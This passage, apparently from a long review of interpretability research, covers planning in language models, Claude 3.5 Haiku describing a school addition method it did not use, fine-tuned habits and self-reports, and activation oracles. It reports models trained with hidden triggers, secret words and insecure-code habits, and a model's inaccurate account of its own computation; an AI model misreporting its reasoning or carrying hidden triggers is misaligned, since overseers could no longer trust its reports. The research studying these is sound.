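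The Sokoban network already makes one forecast that depends on how it will play. Besides choosing a move, it estimates how much reward is still to come. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably gets this estimate by counting the squares on its planned paths. If so, it forecasts its score from its plan for the current level and needs no information about the habits that produced the plan.

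## A language model that plans a rhyme and misdescribes its arithmetic

Researchers can ask a language model, unlike the Sokoban agent, how it reached an answer, and compare its reply with the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the model sometimes picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, and that it adds two numbers by one method but describes another when asked.

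A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a line break. Tokens are the model's only actions, so a plan representation would be an internal state that encodes a later token and influences the tokens written before that one.

### Tracing influences through a replacement model

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes the computation hard to follow. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a replacement model that approximates the original using features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a certain rhyming sound. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only around a hundred are active at each token.

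The approximation is rough. In tests that excluded the easiest prompts, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement's errors by adding error terms, which they can't interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

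With these fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is A = a × w, where a is the first feature's activation and w is the weight of the connection. In a hypothetical example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "Texas" feature adds 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph maps these influences from the words of the prompt to the model's next token. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers discard the weakest parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

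When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another straight from Dallas to Austin. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model can give the same output by a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by suppressing the original model's features for Texas and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

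### The rhyme comes before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

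When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed because, as the graph for the word "like" shows, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". The planned rhyme was helping to select an earlier word, much as an encoded later step made the Sokoban agent push a box aside first.

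The researchers also suppressed both planned words and activated a feature for "green" instead, trying this at one token after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

To test whether the effect was more general, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so they may have counted some near misses.

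The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or it may plan some words for which the replacement model has no features.

The "green" feature is active wherever the word appears, even misspelled, so its activity alone doesn't indicate a plan. It represents a plan when it is active before the word is due and affects what the model writes in the meantime. This is not enough for a self-model. The "rabbit" features, for example, encode how one line will end but carry no information about how the model usually writes poems.

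### Adding without carrying

For 36 + 59, the attribution graph has two main paths, which run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had looked up 6 + 9 in a table.

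The two results together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer. This method doesn't need a separate step for carrying, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes what the last digits contribute.

The lookup features are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The features for 6 + 9 are active there, and the model predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with the features for 9 + 9, it predicted 1998.

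They then asked the model for 36 + 59 in a conversation, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for this answer contained the same groups of features as before, so being in a conversation had not made the model switch to the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes. Training adjusted its weights until it got sums right, by whatever method worked. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people describe carrying the one. This is plausible, but the graph covers only the answer, so they inferred the explanation's source without tracing it.

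The features in the graph carry information about the numbers, such as their size and last digit. The method itself is in the connections between features, just as tit for tat's strategy is in its code. So a model can add correctly this way without having any information it could report about the method.

The evidence that the model plans its rhyme is stronger than the evidence that it misdescribes its arithmetic. For the rhyme, the researchers found an internal state and changed the line by changing that state. The claim that the model did not carry the one rests partly on not finding that step in the graphs, which leave out much of the computation, so the model might do some carrying in a part they miss. Even so, its explanation omits the estimate of the sum's size, for which there is direct evidence. One false explanation also doesn't show how reliably the model describes itself in general.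 Measuring that requires testing many of its predictions about its own behaviour.

The same study found something closer to a self-model. Some of the model's features are active when it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model act as if it knew something it didn't. The researchers are unsure whether this reflects knowledge of what the model knows or only a guess from how familiar a name is. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name, wrongly guessed that it could name one of that person's papers, and gave a false answer.

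### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample, and even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their findings therefore show that the model can plan a rhyme but not how often it does.

One gap is that the graphs copy the attention patterns, so they can show that information about "grab it" reached the line break but not why the model moved it there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

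Another problem is that Claude's weights are not public. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues object that the evidence for planned rhymes consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software for producing attribution graphs of models whose weights anyone can download. Several groups have since looked for planning in such models, using these graphs or simpler methods.

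### Rhymes in open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word, and if suppressing it early removed that word and also changed both the next token and something in between. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model had apparently improvised.

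The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in this programming language. It wrote a comma after the list's name, which left room for an instruction containing the 1. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", it wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test. It improvised on other tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next within a task.

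Maar and colleagues used steering vectors to test 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they computed a vector from lines with each rhyme and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that such lines lead up to their rhymes, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that even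 models with only a billion parameters plan ahead.

In every model, steering worked at the last word of the first line. But this edit may have changed the model's record of what it read, rather than a plan, so that it continued as if the line had ended in "pain". The stored bit in tit for tat is ambiguous in the same way. Steering at the line break is better evidence of a plan like Claude's, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

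Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to read the coming rhyme word. In the largest model of each of three families, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the next token, and the difference tended to grow with size. They then patched in activations at the line break from a prompt that called for a different rhyme:

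| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Does patching the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | yes, in up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen3 32B | yes | almost never |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | almost never |

All three models use the rhyme information at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma later uses the copy at the line break. In Gemma, the switch happens around layer 30, about halfway through the network, and five attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) account for most of it. The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent, but the difference between Gemma and the other two models is much larger than that uncertainty. Llama is more than twice Gemma's size, so size alone doesn't produce this kind of planning.

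The position of the edit also matters in small models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, originally reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have a planning site like Claude's. In one poem, activating a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46 percent, but only when done at the last token before the rhyme. A later correction to the paper reports that the same edit at the line break has no effect in these models. An edit just before a word can change that word whether or not the model chose it in advance, so this result is compatible with improvisation.

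### Writing "an" before "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning by two effects of an internal state. The state must cause the model to produce a specific later word or concept, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit, which they call backward planning. They argue that steering a model towards a rhyme shows only forward planning.

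Their simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the next two sometimes chose "an" correctly, and only the largest did so reliably.

Features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", were active before the article, and suppressing them made the models less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models more likely to choose "an" where they had failed to do so. These models apparently had the mechanism but did not activate it strongly enough. Most of the features' influence passed through other features, such as those for choosing an article, instead of directly raising the probability of "an". When the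 researchers repeated the interventions but stopped them from affecting any other features, the effects became much weaker.

The couplets gave a different result. Steering the larger models changed their rhymes, with success rates of up to about 40 percent, but the rest of the line did not seem to change to fit the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering and had the steered model complete both, it produced the new rhyme equally often. Their graphs suggest that, as the second line nears its end, features that mark the end of a line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, the largest models did have features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night".

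This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models and found that the earlier words did lead up to the rhyme. The results may differ because Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line's own words could suggest a rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer. The steering may have hidden a smaller effect of the words in between. The definitions differ too, since Maar and colleagues count preparing for any word in a rhyme family as planning.

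Claude's activations also encoded "habit", a word it did not use. Evidence that open models encode the options they reject is mixed. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that, on short problems, a model's activations carried 7.6 times as much information about a correct but unchosen continuation as about an unrelated decoy. On long problems, they carried 1.45 times as much. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode unchosen paths with a probe, but it did worse than a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. In a later test that removed some shortcuts, the score was 52 percent, where guessing would give 50. Sion does not conclude that the models lack such representations.

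Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models' training may discourage planning. For most of it, models predict the next token of a text that someone else wrote. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can go on to predict "accountant" without having prepared for it. Models that learn by reinforcement from their own outputs must continue from their earlier choices, as the Sokoban agent did, and may therefore face more pressure to plan.

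## Language models that name habits they were trained into

Claude described its own method of addition incorrectly, but models sometimes describe habits more accurately when researchers have trained those habits into them. The researchers do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. They can train one copy of a model to take risks and another to choose cautiously. This gives them a strategy that varies between versions of one system, which they lacked with the Sokoban agent, and they can check whether the system's self-description varies with it.

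Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, describe its training examples as invented scenarios, each with a risky option and a safe one. The model learns always to pick the risky option, for example by choosing an even chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, but no label marks the option as risky. When researchers then ask the fine-tuned model about itself in a new conversation, it calls itself risk-seeking. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran their own version, with questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100.

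The new conversation contains none of the model's choices, so the model can't infer the habit by rereading them. The training examples contained no description of the habit either. So fine-tuning must have changed something inside the model that affects both the choices and the description.

### Habits made of numbers

A model that has to answer "risk" or "safety" will be right half the time by guessing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained habits that are much harder to guess. They invented 100 agents and gave each one a type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each agent had a weight for each attribute, drawn at random between −100 and +100. The agent multiplied each attribute by its weight, added up the results and chose the option with the higher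 total.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and +20 for quiet, and ignore the other three attributes. A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for quiet gets −54 + 16 = −38. One that scores 0.3 and 0.2 gets −18 + 4 = −14, so Macbeth chooses the noisier condo with the lower ceiling, a preference one would not guess from common sense.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing the models any attribute weights. They then had the models make new choices for each agent and used those choices to estimate the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

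| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights with weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use with reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in use with the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in use with reported weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row shows that the models were not just guessing what most people would want. But their reports were far from precise, because a correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights.

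For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half the agents and tested it on the other half. The training also helped with 100 new agents whose preferences the models had to imagine, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

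Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models produce these reports by introspection. Learning to choose by certain weights might also have disposed the models to state those weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring of the decision as it happens.

A stored description can still be a self-model, as it was in the third tit-for-tat program. But it is unclear whose dispositions these models describe, because a model uses the same weights to play Macbeth and Thor. A novelist can say what a character looks for in a home without knowing much about her own taste. The reports show that the models have usable information about how they play each character, which is narrower than knowledge of their own habits.

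### Nearly the same vector everywhere

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can't look inside the model for the cause of these reports. Wang and colleagues studied the risk habit in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it with adapters, small trainable additions that leave the model's original weights unchanged. An adapter on a single layer, around layer 22, made the model describe its attitude to risk as accurately as adapters on every layer did.

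Because fine-tuning altered only one layer, the researchers could run that layer with and without the adapter and subtract one output from the other to get the vector that fine-tuning adds at each token. They calculated this vector for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

They compared these 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Almost every pair had a similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter added a vector along the same line even in a passage about a naval battle, where the model had no choice to make. In effect, fine-tuning had produced something close to a steering vector.

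Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a single vector, which they trained on the same choices and added only at the last token before the model's answer. With this vector, the otherwise unchanged model described itself at least as well as the fine-tuned one. They also took the vector from an adapter trained on safe choices and looked up the tokens it most directly promotes. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet".

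Their explanation, which they call a "fuzzy hypothesis", is that the original model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks. Pushing the activations towards that concept changes the model's choices and its self-description together.

In another experiment, which fits this less well, they taught the model what a numerical function does while calling it by a meaningless code name, and the model could then describe the function. Vectors trained from different random starting points had low similarity to one another and to the vector from the code name to the function's real name. At least in this task, many different vectors can have the same effect, so finding one that works does not identify the model's own representation of the concept.

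### A smaller change and two unrelated directions

Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the adapter to the smallest possible size, called rank 1. If x is the input to a layer and W its original weights, the layer's new output is

h = Wx + s(A·x)B,

where A and B are trained vectors and s is a fixed scale. A·x is a single number, so the adapter can only add a larger or smaller amount of B, or subtract it. If B is (3, −1), s is 1 and A·x is 2, the adapter adds (6, −2). For an input that makes A·x equal to 0.5, it adds (1.5, −0.5).

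They trained this adapter on one layer for three kinds of habit, each in a different model: taking risks, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it itself. They measured how often each model's answers about itself matched its training.

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
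|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One constant vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The constant vector is the most informative of these changes because it works as well as a rank-1 adapter even though it is the same for every input. The adapter also adds along only one direction, but the amount can depend on the input.

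To compare the habits, Bozoukov and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 Coder 32B on risk and on insecure code. They derived three vectors for each habit, each by a different method. Of the nine cosine similarities between a risk vector and a code vector, seven were within 0.12 of zero, and the other two were −0.27 and 0.19. When they removed the part of a risk vector that lay along a code vector, the rate of accurate self-description for risk stayed at or above 92 percent. Risk vectors produced the self-description that matched the code habit only 18 to 22 percent of the time, and code vectors produced the one that matched the risk habit 10 or 11 percent of the time.

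Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-awareness is domain-specific, and that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" suited to the context. The results show that fine-tuning did not add a general ability to describe oneself, since such an ability should have carried over from one domain to another. But they don't rule out that the original network already had a general mechanism for reporting whatever disposition is active. If it did, fine-tuning only had to supply the disposition, and we would not expect the vectors for risk and for insecure code to overlap.

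### One cause for the choice and the word

These results can also be explained without a self-model. Suppose the vector strengthens everything the model associates with risk. The model would then be more likely to choose a gamble over a sure reward, and more likely to say "risk" when it has to describe itself in one word. The choice and the description would match because the vector influences both, and the model would need no information about how it chooses. Many of the questions that Bozoukov and colleagues asked could be answered this way, because they accept a single word or a number.

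Lindsey (2026) interprets the same result differently in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tests whether models notice concepts injected into their activations. Because Wang and colleagues could produce a self-description with a steering vector, Lindsey infers that models know their own tendencies at least partly through a similar introspective mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) says only that the mechanisms may be related.

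Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state's influence on the description must not pass through anything the model has already written. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state as the model's own, such as "a thought about love", and not directly from the state itself.

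The risk vector plausibly meets the first three criteria. Lindsey illustrates the fourth with a model that tends to say "love" because researchers are stimulating its neurons. When asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin with "I am thinking about", a natural way to start, and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. The common-cause objection is the same point applied to "risk". Lindsey acknowledges that even the injection experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

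The objection does not rule out a self-model, however. Editing the stored description in the self-describing version of tit for tat would also change both its moves and its answers. A vector that changes both a model's choices and its self-description could therefore be acting on a state that carries information about how the model behaves, or on one that carries information only about risk. As Singh and colleagues argue, accurate reports can't settle this kind of dispute, and researchers need experiments for which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

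### Asking about somebody else

One such experiment would keep the risk vector in place and ask the model about another person. A hypothetical version might use these questions:

| Question | If the vector represents risk in general | If it represents the model's own disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer risk or safety? | shifts towards risk | shifts towards risk |
| Does a typical pensioner prefer risk or safety? | shifts towards risk | stays the same |
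| Would your last user prefer a gamble or a sure reward? | shifts towards risk | stays the same |

If only the first answer changed, the common-cause explanation would require the vector to affect the word "risk" only when the question is about the model. Accepting that would be close to accepting that the model represents the disposition as its own.

A change in all three answers would be harder to interpret, because a model might represent its own and other people's preferences in the same way and separately track whose they are. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of shared representations. A probe trained on the preferences of the model's usual assistant character also predicted its preferences when it played other characters. An evil character's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, but at +0.243 with the probe's predictions.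 Lindsey leaves open how far models tie internal states to the assistant in particular.

### Changing the report without the choices

A second experiment would try to change a model's self-description but not its choices, or the reverse. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tried this on four open models of seven or eight billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They made steering vectors for risk from several sources and added each one while the model answered personality questionnaires and, separately, while it played two games. In one game the model could keep turning over cards for more reward, and in the other it could keep pumping up a balloon, each time risking a loss.

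For each combination of method, model and test, they compared the vector's effect with the effects of random vectors. They counted the effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Changed the choices | Changed the self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | weakly and inconsistently |
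| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions seem to affect both the models' choices and their self-descriptions, but much of the effect on the choices came from superficial patterns such as choosing larger quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these patterns from the vectors, only 32 percent of that effect remained. They also combined a vector that changed the choices with one that changed the self-description, pointing them in opposite directions. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of these combinations, depending on the model.

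If these models used a single description of their attitude to risk both to choose and to report, changing the reports should have changed the choices too. A model could still have a self-model that it uses only for reporting, but then its reports should change when its way of playing changes, and they mostly did not.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues, whose vector was trained only on choices and still changed the self-description. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used many kinds of scenario, so the common feature of their risky options was risk. Kocielnik and colleagues derived each choice vector from a single game, and it kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other game. A vector that makes a model turn over more cards may have little to do with risk in general. If this is right, a trained habit changes the self-description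 when the vector behind it matches a concept the model can already name, as the common-cause explanation predicts.

That explanation also predicts that models will have trouble reporting habits that one concept can't describe. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. The trained model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better reports in their version of the experiment, so the failure may not be general.

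The random weights are the hardest case for the common-cause explanation because no familiar concept covers Macbeth's five weights, let alone all 500. Researchers could repeat the study in an open model, look for the activations that encode Macbeth's weight for ceiling height, and edit them to switch the weight from negative to positive. If both his choices and the reported number changed, the model would be using the same information for both. If only one changed, the model would have learned to choose and to report separately, as Claude apparently did with addition.

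### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Researchers can also read a trained habit from a model's activations without asking the model about itself. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. They call such a decoder an activation oracle. It starts as a copy of the model it will examine, and its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h:

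h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula gives the added vector the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, v is multiplied by 5.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the point the activations came from. None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models, but Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models with secrets trained into them.

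One set of models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. For models that followed a secret instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. In a third test, the oracle received the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and the original on the same harmless prompt. An automated investigator used the oracle's replies to guess what the fine-tuning had been about and scored 2 out of 5 on average, which corresponds to identifying the subject, such as risky financial advice. An earlier method did equally well.

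An oracle is a kind of probe with a much larger vocabulary, so its successes don't show that the examined model can use the same information to describe itself. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it. This description comes from the model itself, though the adapter may have created the ability to give it.

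Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that 49.4 percent of an oracle's answers about reasoning problems were vague or generic. Others were specific and wrong. While the examined model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. Before the model answered a sum, the oracle often predicted "10" or "12", whatever the sum was.

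Even a correct answer may not come from the state the researchers want to study. The oracle has learned to reconstruct nearby text, so it can infer an answer from that text, as a human reader would. It is also a language model, so it may have learned the answer in its own training.

But Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracle was good at detecting steering. It detected a weak "pirate" vector before the examined model's text showed any sign of it. They suggest that this explains the good results on fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector everywhere, as Wang and colleagues found, a trained habit may be unusually easy to read. Success with such habits would then be little evidence of how well an oracle would read habits that a model acquired in its ordinary training.

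Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the oracles' training and raised a score for avoiding invented details from 68.8 to 84.6 percent, though they say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. They also found that some oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which hides what they can detect. On a test for answers that defer to the user's opinion, the original oracle was right only half the time, but it leaned more strongly towards "Yes" for a deferential answer than for an independent one 83 percent of the time. Jakkli and colleagues had used the same kind of comparison on a similar task and got at most 60 percent, so the bias towards "No" can't explain their poor result.

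Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers makes those answers more trustworthy. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When they took ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed, 19.4 percent of the questions remained, and the oracle was right on 94.3 percent of those. The method removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it would not catch an oracle that repeats the same wrong answer, such as one that answers "10" to every sum.

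## Whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than outsiders do

A language model may forecast its own behaviour correctly just because it has learned from its training text how AI assistants usually behave. To show privileged access, a model has to predict itself better than another model that has the same evidence about it. Researchers can test this without reading activations, so they can also test commercial models whose weights are secret.

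*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) introduced the version of this test that later studies use. It defines a model M1 as reporting a fact by introspection if the report is correct and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report that fact. This excludes "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6", which many models can work out, and "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which probably appears in the training data. In the experiments, M2 received many examples of M1's behaviour instead of all of M1's training data.

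### Predicting the second letter

In a typical question, the researchers gave the model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the response it would write. If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked for a property of the response rather than the response itself because a model could produce the response by ignoring the question and continuing the sentence. They also asked whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

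Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of task:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
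| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict their own behaviour better than the other model predicts it, so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More examples probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

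A further result suggests that the models were not just recalling their training examples. Suppose a model, when asked for an animal, would write "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. It should then predict that the second letter of its answer will be "a" 70 percent of the time. Llama was trained only on the most likely answers, but on a task of this kind, the average gap between its predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training. The gap was 21.3 for the model trained as an outsider.

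The researchers also fine-tuned the self-predicting version of GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change its behaviour. They gave it no new training on questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent.

Later papers summarise the study by Binder and colleagues in different ways. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites it as showing that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding that models have no privileged access to whether a hint affected their answer. The original contains both results. When Llama predicted whether it would be swayed by cues such as a user asking "Are you sure?", it was right 74.5 percent of the time,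 while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. The study therefore showed that some models, after training, can predict simple properties of their own short answers better than other models can.

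### Privileged access without a self-model

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While processing the question, the model would compute the word it would have written, then that word's second letter. This would explain the failures on reviews and stories, because the model would have to work out a long text before writing anything. The researchers did not look inside the models to test the idea.

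A system that simulates itself can have privileged access without having a self-model. Suppose a programmer gives the one-bit tit-for-tat program a text box and a few lines of code that run an imaginary opponent's moves through its ordinary code. The program can now correctly answer what it would do against a player who always defects, while an observer who has only seen it play cooperative opponents can't. But the program answers by carrying out its strategy, and stores no description of it.

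Success at predicting single answers is therefore evidence of privileged access but not of a self-model. Predictions of a general tendency, such as how often a model gives in to pressure, would be better evidence of a self-model, because a model can't work out a rate from one simulated answer.

### Comparing a model with its near-twins

The advantage may also come from similarity. GPT-4o and Llama differ in design and training data, so perhaps any model similar to Llama would predict it well, and Llama is the model most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) criticises Binder and colleagues for not controlling for this. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start training.

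Their main experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one of them ungrammatical. A model's actual preference is

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability it assigns to each sentence. If it makes the first sentence ten times as probable as the second, D is about 2.3. The researchers also asked each model about the sentences' grammar and calculated a stated preference from the probabilities of its possible answers. They then correlated every model's stated preferences with its own actual preferences and with those of every other model.

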